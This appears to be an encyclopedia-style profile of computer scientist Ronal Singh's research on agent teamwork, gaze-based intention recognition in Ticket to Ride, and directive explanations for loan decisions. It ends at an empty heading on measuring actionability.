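# Ronal Singh: research on human-agent teamwork, intention recognition and explainable AI

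## Career, and the early research on teamwork between agents

Ronal Singh (in full Ronal Rajneshwar Singh) is a computer scientist who studies how people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems work together. He is a Research Fellow in the School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science at the University of Queensland, according to the university's *Dr Ronal Singh* page. His publications begin in 2014 with work on teams made up only of agents, which in this field are programs or robots that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. Later papers add people to the team and cover how a machine can infer a person's intentions, what an explanation of an automated decision should contain, and how AI can support experts such as cybersecurity analysts.

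### From Melbourne to Queensland

Singh holds a doctorate in computer science from the University of Melbourne. The University of Queensland's longer profile of him lists 18 works, all with co-authors. The earliest two, from 2014 and 2016, are papers he wrote with Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg, who were both at Melbourne at the time. Miller co-wrote ten of the 18.

As a research fellow in Melbourne's School of Computing and Information Systems, Singh worked on two projects. The University of Melbourne's *Multimodal human–agent collaboration* page describes one of them, which joined the school's AI and Autonomy Lab with the university's Microsoft Research Centre for Social Natural User Interfaces. A natural user interface takes gaze, touch, voice or gesture as input. The project aimed to build an intelligent assistant based on automated planning, which means computing a sequence of actions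 that leads from a starting state to a goal. For instance, given a map, a parcel and an address, a planner works out the pick-up, route and delivery. A planner can reason only about what its model contains, and the project team thought people were far better at recognising unusual situations and adapting to them. Some planning languages could already represent extra knowledge of this kind, but an AI expert had to add it at the design stage. The team wanted people without that training to supply it while the system was running. Singh's gaze studies, which began to appear in 2018, came out of this collaboration.

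Miller led the other project, on explainable AI: methods that help people understand why an AI system gave a particular output. The University of Melbourne's *Explainable artificial intelligence* page sets out an approach that starts from the recipient, asking what questions people care about and what makes an explanation good for them, as well as how to extract explanations from opaque models. The Australian Research Council, the country's Defence Science and Technology Group and Microsoft Research funded the work. (The page still lists Singh as staff, which is out of date.)

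His four main collaborators at Melbourne had different backgrounds. Miller worked on planning and in 2019 published a long study of social science research on how people explain things to each other. Sonenberg worked with Singh on agent teams from the start, and in 2017 she, Miller and the psychologist Piers Howe argued for bringing the behavioural sciences into explainable AI. Eduardo Velloso studied how people interact with computers through gaze and other bodily input. Frank Vetere specialised in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design systems for them.

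Singh was still at Melbourne in February 2021, according to a preprint by Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, about explanations that name steps a person can take to change a decision. By 2024 he had moved to Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. An author note in Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, records this move and lists Miller at the University of Queensland. Singh has since joined that university. At CSIRO he was one of six team members named on the agency's *CINTEL for Cybersecurity* page, working on how security analysts and AI systems might share the job of sorting through alerts. When CSIRO publicised research from security operations centres in its *AI cybersecurity study*, it quoted his colleague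 Mohan Baruwal Chhetri. The sources for Singh's own positions, including any on AI risk or governance, are his papers.

### Interdependence and shared mental models

The early papers start from interdependence, the degree to which one team member's task depends on what other members do. Singh, Miller and Sonenberg discussed the idea in a 2014 conference paper, *A Preliminary Analysis of Interdependence in Multiagent Systems*. In 2016 they cited that paper and a 1993 study of human work groups by Saavedra, Earley and Van Dyne as sources for a four-level scale.

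*Communication and Shared Mental Models for Teams Performing Interdependent Tasks* (Singh, Sonenberg and Miller, 2016) describes four levels of interdependence, each demanding more coordination than the one before. In a pooled task, members can succeed without interacting. In a sequential task, each member waits for the previous one to finish, as in a relay race. In a reciprocal task, members take turns at parts of the same job, as surgical teams often do. In a team task, members act at the same time and may have to perform a joint action, such as lifting a heavy object together. The researchers left pooled tasks out of their experiment because they considered them too simple to be informative.

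To coordinate, team members need some common understanding of what is going on. Psychologists call this a shared mental model, which is the overlap in what they believe about the task, the world and each other's intentions. A player relies on one when passing the ball to where a teammate is about to be. By 2016, more than a decade of research on human teams had linked shared mental models to better performance, and a few studies had found the same link in teams that included agents.

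To study what team members should share, Singh and colleagues divided the shared mental model into two components. World knowledge consists of beliefs about the current state of the environment and the team. Intentions are what each agent plans to do next, which for a program means its current goals. Earlier experiments had given conflicting results about which was more useful to share. Harbers and colleagues found in 2012 that agents on a sequential task gained more from exchanging intentions, while Wei and colleagues reported in 2014 that beliefs about the world helped more. Li and colleagues added joint actions to a sequential task and found that sharing goals helped more. No one in this line of work had explicitly tested reciprocal tasks.

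### The Blocks World experiment

The 2016 experiment used Blocks World for Teams, a simulation in which agents search rooms for coloured blocks and carry them to a drop zone. Each run had nine rooms, 35 blocks and a target list of six colours. The agents had a map but had to enter a room to see which blocks it held. They could not see one another, so they learned about their teammates only through messages.

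Singh, Sonenberg and Miller built three versions of the job. In the sequential version, one agent delivered the first three blocks and another the last three, although the second could search for its blocks in the meantime. In the reciprocal version, the blocks alternated between two sets of colours and each agent could lift only one set, so each repeatedly had to wait for the other. For the team version, the researchers modified the simulation to include heavy blocks that took two agents to lift. They also let any agent carry any colour and dropped the fixed order of delivery.

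Agents could send six kinds of message. Three counted as intentions: the sender intends to visit a certain room, intends to collect a certain block, or has delivered a block and so may be about to adopt a new goal. The other three counted as world knowledge: the sender has seen a needed block in a certain room, has picked up a block, or has visited a room. The distinction is not sharp, since a delivery is as much a fact about the world as a pick-up.

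Each agent followed fixed rules for responding to messages. Based on messages about intentions, it would not head for a room that a teammate was already heading for, or go after a block that a teammate had already delivered or had claimed, unless the claimed block was heavy. Based on messages about world knowledge, it would not search a room that someone had searched or look for a colour that someone had found, and it moved on to the next colour once a teammate had picked up the current one. When two agents chose the same thing at the same moment, the first to arrive got it.

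In the main set of runs, the agents exchanged world knowledge only, intentions only, or both. The researchers tested these three conditions on each of the three tasks, with two maps and two team sizes (a pair, or four agents in two sub-teams of two). A smaller set of runs added heavy blocks to the sequential and reciprocal tasks and varied which messages the sub-teams sent each other. Together, the two sets covered 48 combinations, each run 30 times, for a total of 1,440 runs. The main outcome was the time the team took to finish.

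They also measured sharedness, the extent to which the agents' mental models overlapped, using a method that Jonker and colleagues devised and Harbers and colleagues extended. Every time an agent dropped a correct block in the drop zone, all the agents logged their current beliefs and goals. The researchers then used each log to answer the same questions and compared the answers. Agreement on a question is the number of answers the agents have in common divided by the number of distinct answers in total. For example, if one agent's log lists rooms 1, 2 and 3 as visited by the team and the other's lists rooms 2, 3 and 4, they have two of four answers in common, so agreement is 0.5. If no agent has an answer, agreement is 0. The overall score was a weighted sum in which world knowledge and intentions each counted for half, and the three kinds of message within each component counted equally.

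The first finding in the paper's abstract is that intentions contribute most when interdependence is high, and world knowledge contributes most when it is low. This describes the pairs well, but the four-agent teams behaved differently.

| Task | Two agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | World knowledge helped more | No significant difference |
| Reciprocal | World knowledge helped more, by a less pronounced margin | Intentions helped more |
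| Team | Intentions helped more | Intentions helped more |

The advantage of world knowledge for pairs on the sequential task was significant at the 5% level, as was the advantage of intentions on the team task in all but two combinations. To show the trend, Singh and colleagues computed an index of each component's influence from the gap between the completion time with both kinds of message and the time with one kind alone. For pairs, the index for intentions rose from sequential to reciprocal to team tasks, while the index for world knowledge fell. For four agents, intentions scored higher in almost every case. The researchers rescaled the index so that its smallest value became 0 and its largest 1, so it shows the direction of the trend but not how much time was gained or lost. They also wrote that intentions contributed more in four-agent teams "across all forms of task interdependence",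 which goes further than the sequential result, where the difference was not significant.

Team size mattered because of duplicated effort. In a pair on the sequential or reciprocal task, each agent had its own blocks to deliver and had little chance of duplicating the other's work. Knowing where its teammate was going therefore helped little, but learning that the teammate had seen one of its blocks saved a search. Intentions were also less useful to pairs on the reciprocal task because two of the three rules for using them applied only in four-agent teams. In those teams, both agents in a sub-team could set off for the same block, and announcing an intention prevented the wasted trip. Pairs faced the same risk on the team task, because any agent could take a block of any colour.

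This complicates the explanation based on interdependence. Moving from the sequential task to the team task introduced joint lifting, but it also removed the fixed order and the division of colours between agents, and the experiment did not measure how much each change contributed to the shift towards intentions. Singh, Sonenberg and Miller allow for this in their conclusion, writing that knowing others' intentions becomes more valuable when several members may be working on a single sub-task, because the potential for interference also grows. This could also partly explain the earlier disagreement. Harbers and colleagues, who found in favour of intentions, had used teams similar to the four-agent ones, while the finding of Wei and colleagues in favour of beliefs matches the result for pairs. Singh, Sonenberg and Miller also suggested that the studies may have differed in how effectively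 their agents used the information they received.

In one condition of the runs with heavy blocks and sub-teams, agents shared their intentions only within the sub-team and sent world knowledge to everyone. In another, they did the reverse. Partners received both kinds of message in each condition, so the only difference was what the sub-teams told each other. Teams finished significantly faster when the sub-teams exchanged world knowledge rather than intentions (p = 0.009). Agents benefited from knowing their partner's plans, but from the other pair they mostly needed to know where things were.

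The number of messages did not correlate with performance, and in some cases, especially in the larger teams, the teams that communicated more did worse. This happened because a rule made agents look two blocks ahead, so when one agent reported a useful block, several went after it at once. Agents that shared only their intentions had to search for themselves and spread out more. Singh and colleagues acknowledged that a different look-ahead rule could reduce the problem, and concluded that extra information can hurt performance if the designer has not considered how the agents will use it. In about two-thirds of the combinations, agents also sent significantly fewer messages about intentions than about the world.

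Teams whose agents' models overlapped more (higher "sharedness") generally finished faster, as in human teams. On the team task, teams that exchanged intentions had the highest sharedness at all six deliveries and were the fastest at most of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks that overlap itself speeds a team up, because the choice of messages determined both how much the agents' models overlapped and which rules they could apply. Overlap and speed would therefore tend to rise together whether or not one caused the other.

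The paper first appeared in a volume of best papers from the workshops of the 2016 conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems.

### How far the result carries over to people

Singh, Sonenberg and Miller hoped their findings would help in designing agents that communicate well with human teammates. However, no people took part in the experiment, and several of its results depend on assumptions that are true of these programs but doubtful for people. Each agent responded to each message in one prescribed way and inferred nothing its teammates had left unsaid. When an agent heard that a partner was on its way to a heavy block, it could have worked out that help would soon be needed, but the researchers had programmed it to wait until the partner asked. A person would often go to help at once, and so would benefit more from the same message about intentions. People can also negotiate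 over who does what, which these agents could not.

The measure of sharedness is also hard to apply to human teammates, because it relies on reading each agent's beliefs and goals from a log, and people have no such log. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, found it still unclear how the concept differs in teams that mix people and AI, under what conditions shared models form in such teams, and how to quantify them. Walsh, in the Georgia Tech doctoral dissertation *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, holds that a human-AI team must keep a shared understanding of its environment, its goals and the constraints on the problem to do better than an individual. This shared understanding includes both of the components from 2016, but Walsh does not rank them.

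Research with people gives firmer support to the warning about too much information. Bhaskara, writing for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, looked at studies of transparency, meaning how much an autonomous system discloses to its human operator. More transparency improved some aspects of the teamwork, but the highest level did not always give the best outcome. The cause may differ from the one in the simulation, where extra messages did harm because a crude rule sent several agents after one block. A human operator has limited attention, and every additional message uses some of it.

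The reasoning about duplicated effort seems most likely to apply to mixed teams of humans and agents. Two people who might pick the same job benefit from saying which one they are taking, while two people with separate jobs benefit more from tips about where to find things. Which kind of message helped more on a given task depended on the rules the researchers wrote, so that ranking seems less likely to carry over. The simulated agents were also designed to announce each intention as soon as they formed it. People seldom do this, so a machine that needs to know what a human teammate is about to do has to infer it from behaviour.

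## Inferring intentions from gaze and actions, 2018 to 2021

Intention recognition means inferring what someone is trying to do from their behaviour. Researchers often call it goal recognition when the person is trying to reach an end state, such as being in a particular city. Between 2018 and 2021, Singh and his co-authors studied how a machine could do this from the actions a person has already taken and where they look. They tested most of their models on a board game in which players try to keep their plans secret.

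### Planning in reverse

A goal recogniser infers a goal from actions, the reverse of a planner, which computes actions that reach a given goal. Earlier systems usually compared the actions with a library of known plans and worked poorly when someone departed from it. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 conference paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, used an ordinary planner to generate the plans instead.

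Their method needs a list of possible goals. For each goal G, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest plan that does not. Subtracting the second cost from the first gives a cost difference, Δ. The probability of seeing those actions from someone who is pursuing G is then

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

where β is a positive constant that sets how heavily extra cost counts against a goal. If the actions lie on a good path to G, Δ is low and the probability is high. If they would be a detour, Δ is high and the probability is low. Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with the prior, P(G), which is how probable the goal seemed before anyone saw the actions:

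P(G | O) ∝ P(O | G) · P(G)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the method rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 version kept only the goals for which the observed actions were part of an optimal plan, so a single wasted step could rule out the true goal. With probabilities, a detour only makes a goal less likely. In one of their examples, an agent wanders across a grid towards one of six goals. The method at first rates three wrong goals as most likely, but by the eleventh step it identifies the right one.

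The method assumes that actions have predictable effects, that the agent and the observer both know the starting state, and that the agent prefers efficient plans. It can also be slow. A test with 20 possible goals required solving 40 planning problems, which took an optimal planner about 1,400 seconds when half of the actions had been observed. Later researchers reduced the number of plans needed. Ramírez and Geffner gave every goal the same prior in their experiments because they had no reason to favour any.

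### Gaze as the prior

In *Combining Planning with Gaze for Online Human Intention Recognition*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2018) used gaze to supply that missing prior. They reasoned that people usually look at something before acting on it, and look less at places where they have already acted.

They illustrated the idea with a traveller who goes from Santa Fe to Denver. Oklahoma City is then an unlikely destination, because a direct road leads there from Santa Fe. The move does not help an observer choose between Seattle, Calgary and Winnipeg, which are equally far from Denver on the map. But if the traveller has been looking at the road from Helena to Seattle, Seattle becomes the best guess.

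An eye tracker records fixations, the periods when the eyes rest on one target. In the 2018 model, a fixation had to last at least 60 milliseconds (ms). Each possible intention i gets a fixation score from the total time spent looking at its target and the number of fixations on it:

score(i) = log(λ · time(i) + (1 − λ) · count(i))

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The researchers set it to 0.8 to favour time over count, and multiplied the count by 60 ms to put the two on a similar scale. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores gives the prior, P(i | gaze).

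The logarithm makes each further second of looking at a target add less to the prior than the one before, so the prior can adjust more quickly when a player changes their mind. Without it, a target the player had studied for a long time would dominate the prior until the player had looked at a new one for just as long. Singh and colleagues considered discounting older fixations instead, but a person may stop looking at a target once the plan is settled, and discounting would then erase a real intention.

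The last step multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the actions:

P(i | actions, gaze) ∝ P(actions | i) · P(i | gaze)

This product is valid only if, once the intention is known, a person's gaze provides no further information about their actions. To make the assumption more plausible, the researchers discarded gaze data about an intention once the person had carried it out. They accepted that past actions affect where people look next.

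To calculate the likelihood, the model compares two plans for each intention, one that includes the actions so far and an optimal plan made without regard to them. In the experiment, the comparison function counted the routes that the two plans shared, so a high value meant a good fit, although the paper's name for it, "costdiff", suggests the opposite. The count also isn't adjusted for a plan's length, so a long plan can outscore a short one that fits equally well.

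Here is an invented example with two possible intentions, claiming route A and claiming route B:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking | 3,000 ms | 600 ms |
| Fixations | 5 | 2 |
| 0.8 × time + 0.2 × (fixations × 60 ms) | 2,460 | 504 |
| Natural logarithm | 7.81 | 6.22 |
| Prior from gaze | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Routes shared by the two plans | 1 | 2 |
| Final probability | 0.39 | 0.61 |

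The player looked at A five times as long as at B, but the actions fit B better, and B ends up with the higher probability. Without the logarithm, the prior for A would be 0.83 and A would be the more likely intention, with a final probability of about 0.71. The scores also depend on the unit of time. If time were measured in seconds, the score for B would be negative, which makes no sense as a probability.

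### The Ticket to Ride study

Singh and colleagues tested the model on the digital version of Ticket to Ride. Players claim routes between neighbouring cities on a map of North America and score points by connecting pairs of distant cities named on their secret ticket cards. Only one player can claim each route, so a player who guesses an opponent's plan can block it.

Twenty pairs of players took part, with the members of each pair in separate rooms. Each pair played an ordinary game, then one in which the first player could see a live heatmap of where the second was looking. The second player knew about the eye tracker but not the heatmap. The researchers analysed only the second player's gaze, which gave them 20 games averaging 21 minutes each.

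The researchers compared the full model with a version that used actions alone. Each version listed the ten routes it rated most likely out of 79, and a prediction counted as correct if the player's route was on the list. To keep the planning simple, they assumed players always held the cards they needed.

Accuracy was 71% with gaze and 47% without it. Gaze improved accuracy in 16 of the 20 games, made no difference in three and reduced it in one. The full model also recognised intentions earlier, on average 327 seconds before the player acted, compared with 233 seconds without gaze. Computing time was about the same (76 and 79 ms), partly because the planner considered only routes that the player had looked at.

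The results table labels the accuracy figures "precision", which normally means the share of predictions that are correct. Precision usually falls as a system makes more guesses, but here it rose from 55% for the single top-ranked route to 71% for ten routes. The label may therefore be wrong, and the gap between the systems with and without gaze is more informative than either figure alone. In an article for The Conversation, Velloso and Miller reported the single-route figures, 55% with gaze and 23% without, as the share of next moves the system predicted correctly.

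Gaze was least useful when players tried to block each other. In those games, players changed their plans quickly and often acted at once, so old fixations pointed to routes they had given up. The logarithm slows the growth of a score but never lowers it, so these fixations stayed in the prior. The planner also could not represent blocking, so the model would treat a player who studied a route to obstruct the opponent as one who wanted that route for a ticket. Singh and colleagues suggested filtering out old or noisy gaze data, but left this for later work.

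### When people mislead with their eyes

The players in the 2018 analysis had no reason to disguise where they looked. *Looks can be deceiving* (Newn, Allison and colleagues, 2018) studied players who did. Players could work out an opponent's plans better when they saw a live display of the opponent's gaze. When players knew their own gaze was on display, they tried to mislead, for instance by staring at a decoy route or looking all over the board, but they could not avoid giving some information away.

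Singh, Miller and colleagues (2020) took up this problem in a journal extension of their model, *Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition*. They modelled vision more realistically, counting a fixation towards nearby targets as well, and extended the predictions from single routes to players' longer-term goals. They also compared the combined model with one that used only gaze, which the 2018 study had not done. With 40 players, adding gaze to the action-based model improved accuracy by 22% and allowed it to recognise intentions about 90 seconds earlier. When gaze was deceptive or partly unrelated to the task, the combined model was still 9% more accurate than models that used only gaze or only actions.

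The 2020 model tolerated deceptive gaze but made no attempt to detect it. Le, Singh and Miller (2021), in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, tried to do so. Their starting point was that an ordinary fixation lasts about 300 ms, and that people who want to mislead tend to stare at a false target for longer. They gave each target an "honesty degree" between 0 and 1:

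honesty = 1 / (1 + e^(0.05 × (looking time − 350 ms)))

Honesty is about 0.99 at 250 ms, 0.5 at 350 ms and below 0.01 at 450 ms. The model uses this value to transfer some of the credit for suspicious looks to other targets, on the theory that a deceiver watches the real goal from the corner of the eye. The 2020 model gave most credit to whatever lay at the centre of gaze, but the new one gives more to targets further away, up to the edge of vision. It also multiplies each target's probability by its honesty, so a target that attracts long stares becomes less likely.

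Le and colleagues also removed the logarithm. They reasoned that early looks are the most reliable, because a deceiver has to find the real goal at the start and hides it afterwards. As before, they multiplied the result by the likelihood of the actions.

The honesty formula applies a 350 ms threshold to the total time spent looking at a target, although the threshold comes from research on single fixations. As a result, two ordinary looks of 300 ms each would make a target appear almost completely dishonest.

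The researchers tested the model on two games. In the first game, 30 people steered a vehicle across a grid to a destination, playing three rounds of ten maps each. They played the first round normally. In the second round, they had to choose a path that would mislead an observer. In the third round, they learned that the system would use their gaze to infer their goal, and tried to mislead it with both their path and their eyes. In the second game, Ticket to Ride, half of the 40 players knew that their opponent could see their gaze.

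The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model identifies true goals without raising false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Game and condition | Actions alone | 2018 model | 2021 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: honest path and gaze | 0.829 | 0.697 | 0.753 |
| Grid: deceptive path, honest gaze | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.336 |
| Grid: deceptive path and gaze | 0.427 | 0.284 | 0.425 |
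| Ticket to Ride: natural gaze | 0.307 | 0.457 | 0.740 |
| Ticket to Ride: deceptive gaze | 0.301 | 0.308 | 0.949 |

On the grid, the 2021 model regained the accuracy that the 2018 model lost to deceptive gaze. It was no more accurate than using actions alone, but it reached the right answer earlier. Le and colleagues thought the task was too easy for gaze to reveal much, because players could remember where the destination was and had little need to look at it again. When people disguised their path but not their gaze, the simple 2018 gaze score, which ignored actions, had the largest area of all the models (0.423).

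In Ticket to Ride, where players had to keep searching a crowded map, the 2021 model predicted best by a wide margin. It gave deceptive players' true routes an average probability of 59%, compared with 45% for the 2018 model and 12% for actions alone. Oddly, it scored higher on deceptive players than on the others. The formula may have captured something particular to how the informed players looked at this board, so the 0.949 result needs confirmation on new games.

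### Telling a player what the opponent intends

In 2019, members of the Melbourne group built the 2018 model into an agent that told one player in the game Ticket to Ride its prediction of the opponent's plans. The agents in Singh's 2016 simulation had instead announced their own intentions.

To learn how such an agent should phrase its messages, the researchers first had 20 people play its part. Each watched a recorded game, which they believed was live, with a heatmap of one player's gaze, and sent predictions and explanations to an imaginary teammate. The researchers drew a template from the 246 usable messages. A full message named the expected route and supported that prediction with what the opponent had already claimed, where they had been looking and what they would probably do next.

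In the main study, 30 players each played three games against an opponent who did not know they were getting help. In one game, the players saw the opponent's gaze as a heatmap. In another, they received a detailed prediction with an explanation every two minutes, and in the third, a short prediction every minute. The agent made the predictions, and a researcher turned them into sentences using fixed rules.

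The agent did not improve players' performance or reduce their mental workload, and players' ratings of the three kinds of help did not differ significantly. A third of the players called the heatmap distracting, and a third said the written predictions took time to work out, mostly because those players did not know the map well. Players generally preferred short messages to detailed ones. Some complained that the agent repeated plans that did not affect them, or failed to warn them that the opponent was about to block a route.

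On earlier recordings, the agent had identified plans better than people who watched the heatmap, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.57 against 0.37. Accurate predictions were therefore not enough to help. The researchers concluded that an agent should keep track of what its user already knows and intends, and send only what is relevant. They also suggested drawing predicted routes on the map so that players wouldn't need to find the cities.

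### Newer methods, and the limits of a board game

The 2018 model chose from a fixed list of intentions. Much recent work uses large pretrained models to remove that restriction. *MindEye-OmniAssist* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistive robot that uses a neural network to work out from gaze which objects a person wants to use, and a language model to infer the task. Looking at coffee, a cup and a kettle, for example, suggests that the person wants to make coffee. The robot asks the person to confirm with a glance before it acts. It recognised the intention in 52 of 55 trials and completed the task in 41, so most failures came after recognition.

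*Intent at a Glance* (2026) uses a model that handles both images and text to let people control a robot by gaze alone, without task-specific training. *Gaze-to-text Generation* (2026) describes a system that turns eye movements into a free-form description of a person's goal. Its training data include explanations of eye movements written by a language model. Researchers are still studying how best to present gaze to such models. *Gaze2HOI* (2026) compares listing the coordinates as text with marking them on the video as a dot, a trail or a bright spot.

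Other researchers still use Bayes' rule to combine gaze and action. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) had 20 people steer a robot arm with a game controller while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Their system multiplies the likelihood of the movement by the likelihood of the gaze, assuming the two are independent once the goal is known. As the goal estimate becomes more certain, the robot takes over more of the movement. People picked up an item in 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two earlier methods. Genua and colleagues have not tested the system without gaze, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from gaze.

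Singh and colleagues chose planning partly because it needs no training data and lets people inspect the reasoning behind a prediction. However, someone must specify the possible goals and actions, which is unusually easy in Ticket to Ride. The rules define every legal move, and each route occupies a known area of the screen, so the system can map a fixation directly to a possible intention. Gaze would be harder to interpret in a kitchen or a factory, where a person might look at a tool to use it, to avoid it or for no reason.

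The game is also slow enough to allow a warning five minutes ahead, because players take turns and build their connections piece by piece. A robot sharing a workbench with someone may have only a second or two. The evidence for the later models also lacks variety, because the 2020 and 2021 analyses of Ticket to Ride both used games that Newn and colleagues had recorded, and the only other task was the grid. There, gaze made predictions earlier but no more accurate. People doing familiar work already know where everything is, so they may resemble the grid players more than the Ticket to Ride players.

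## Explanations that tell people what they can do, 2018 to 2025

The gaze-reading assistant predicted an opponent's plans well, but its users complained about messages they could not act on. Singh's work on explainable AI addresses the same problem for people affected by automated decisions. In 2018 he published a conference paper with Prashan Madumal, Joshua Newn and Frank Vetere, *Interaction design for explainable AI*. As its title suggests, it treats explanation as an interaction between a person and a machine that someone has to design. From 2021, Singh and a larger group applied this idea to cases such as a refused loan, and studied what an explanation must contain for the applicant to act on it.

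### What a counterfactual leaves out

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have led a system to a different decision. For example, someone refused a loan on an income of $48,000 might learn that $51,000 would have been enough. One purpose of such explanations is recourse, a person's ability to change an unfavourable automated decision by changing their circumstances.

In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a way to compute counterfactuals. Let x be the applicant's data, f the model that makes the decision and y′ the decision the applicant wants. The counterfactual c is the set of data that makes this sum as small as possible:

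loss(f(c), y′) + distance(x, c)

The first term is large while the model still refuses the loan, and the second grows as c moves away from the applicant's real data. The result is a small change that reverses the decision. The distance is usually the sum of the changes in each feature, with each change divided by how much that feature typically varies. Without this division, a $1,000 change in income would count for far more than closing a credit card.

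Even a small change to an applicant's data may be impossible to make in practice. A loan applicant who learns that approval required no defaults in the past five years cannot undo a default. In 2019, Ustun, Spangher and Liu restricted the search for counterfactuals to features that people can change, but only some people can raise their income. Researchers therefore often offered several counterfactuals, hoping that one would suit the recipient.

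Singh and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that even a suitable counterfactual gives, in planning terms, the starting state and the goal but not the actions that lead from one to the other. Ustun and colleagues used the word "action" to mean a change in the value of a feature, such as a $12,000 rise in income, but a person needs to know what to do to raise their income.

### Directive explanations as plans

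A directive explanation is a counterfactual explanation that also names actions for reaching the changed circumstances. Singh and colleagues define it formally as six items:

(x, c, π, f, y, y′)

Here x, c, f and y′ are as before, y is the decision the person received, and π is a policy, meaning a rule that gives the action to take in each state. The policy must lead from x to c, or at least make reaching c more likely.

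To find a policy, the researchers model the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing choices whose results are uncertain. It has five parts:

- the possible states, which here are versions of the applicant's data
- the actions available
- the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each other state
- the reward for each such move, which can include the cost of the action
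- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

The process starts at x, and the applicant earns the main reward when they reach a state the model would approve. Costs can differ from person to person. A planner, or a program that learns by trial and error, looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

In an invented example, a loan applicant needs a higher income and can try two things, once each. Asking for a promotion takes 1 unit of effort and works 30% of the time. Looking for a second job takes 5 units and works 80% of the time. Getting the loan is worth 10 units, and delay doesn't matter. On its own, asking for a promotion is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, and looking for a second job is worth 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3. The best policy is to ask for the promotion first and look for a second job only if the employer refuses, which is worth 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.1. The opposite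 order is worth 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4. If the applicant has small children and a second job would take 9 units of effort, it is no longer worth trying, and the best policy is only to ask for a promotion.

The example also shows that a lender would need information missing from the applicant's file, such as the chance of a promotion and the cost of a second job. For their study, Singh and colleagues took common recommendations from financial advice websites. They also built a proof of concept using Q-learning, a method that learns from repeated trials which action works best in each state, and generated directives for some of their loan cases. They then wrote all the explanations by hand, using these directives as examples.

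### The loan study

The study used 15 loan applications from a public dataset. A statistical model trained on that data, with an accuracy of 85%, had refused nine and approved six. One of the refused applicants, whom the researchers called Evan, wanted to borrow $12,500 over 60 months. He had a poor credit rating and earned $30,000. By changing one value at a time, the researchers found that an income above $42,000 would have been enough. They wrote three explanations for him:

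| Type | What Evan would learn |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | He needs an income above $42,000, and with one he could have had the loan |
| Specific directive | He needs an income above $42,000, and could get a promotion, a second job or a new job |
| Generic directive | He needs an income above $42,000, and should find ways to increase his income |

The generic version was meant to give the applicant direction but leave the choice of action to them. A specific directive was supposed to name one action, although Evan's named three.

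Singh and colleagues recruited 70 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 16 whose written answers suggested they had not engaged with the task. The remaining 54 played a loan officer who had to tell the customer the decision, and ranked the three explanations for each of the 15 cases. The specific directive came first in 49% of the 810 rankings, the generic directive in 26% and the non-directive explanation in 25%. The non-directive explanation came last in 52%.

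These totals mix two different situations. When the model had approved a loan, the explanation described what would have led to a refusal, so the "directive" told customers how to lose the loan. One approved applicant, Amir, would have learned that he could go over the limit by increasing the spending limit on his credit card. Separating the approved and refused cases in the researchers' counts gives a clearer result:

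| First choice | Specific directive | Generic directive | Non-directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refused (486 rankings) | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Loan approved (324 rankings) | 40% | 28% | 31% |

Recourse matters only after a refusal, and in those cases participants preferred specific advice more strongly than the headline figure suggests. The researchers also estimated the result without the generic option by reassigning its first choices to whichever of the other two explanations each participant had ranked higher. The specific directive was then preferred 69% of the time. They cautioned that participants might have chosen differently if they had been offered only two explanations.

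Evan's case was the main exception among the refusals. First choices split almost evenly, with 20 for the specific directive, 19 for the non-directive explanation and 15 for the generic directive. Of the 54 participants, 26 ranked the specific directive last, compared with at most 16 in any other case. Many found the advice to earn more condescending or impolite. One wrote that getting a better job is "easier said than done", and another thought the advice unreasonable during the COVID-19 pandemic. Financial websites often give the same advice, so people may accept it when they look it up themselves but not when a lender gives it. By contrast, 38 participants chose the specific directive for Julie, whose debts were too high for her income but who could fix this by paying off her car loan.

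Participants also differed widely in how often they preferred the non-directive explanation, from none of the 15 cases to 12. Some liked its plain statement of the facts and the exact threshold, while others preferred generic advice because it left more options open. Singh and colleagues concluded that a designer cannot decide in advance which type will suit everyone.

### From preference to recourse

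The study measured which explanation people would choose to give. Loan officers must consider how a customer will react, but they don't have to act on the advice themselves. Some participants tried to judge whether an action was feasible and said they needed to know more about the customer's finances. A real applicant would know their own finances, and might be more grateful for the advice or more offended by it.

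Participants may also have preferred the directive explanations partly because the non-directive one was repetitive. To keep all three about the same length, the researchers padded it by restating the counterfactual, so Evan was told twice that he needed $42,000.

The journal version, published in 2023 with Henrietta Lyons as an additional author, broadened the evidence with two online studies, one quantitative and one qualitative, each covering employee satisfaction as well as credit scoring. People significantly preferred both forms of directive explanation to the non-directive form, whereas in the preprint the generic directive form had received barely more first choices than the non-directive one. The journal version still found that individual preferences and social factors affected the choice, and that choosing an explanation requires information about the recipient. Both versions examined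 which explanations people preferred and how they perceived them, so neither establishes that directives help people obtain a different decision.

### Measuring actionability

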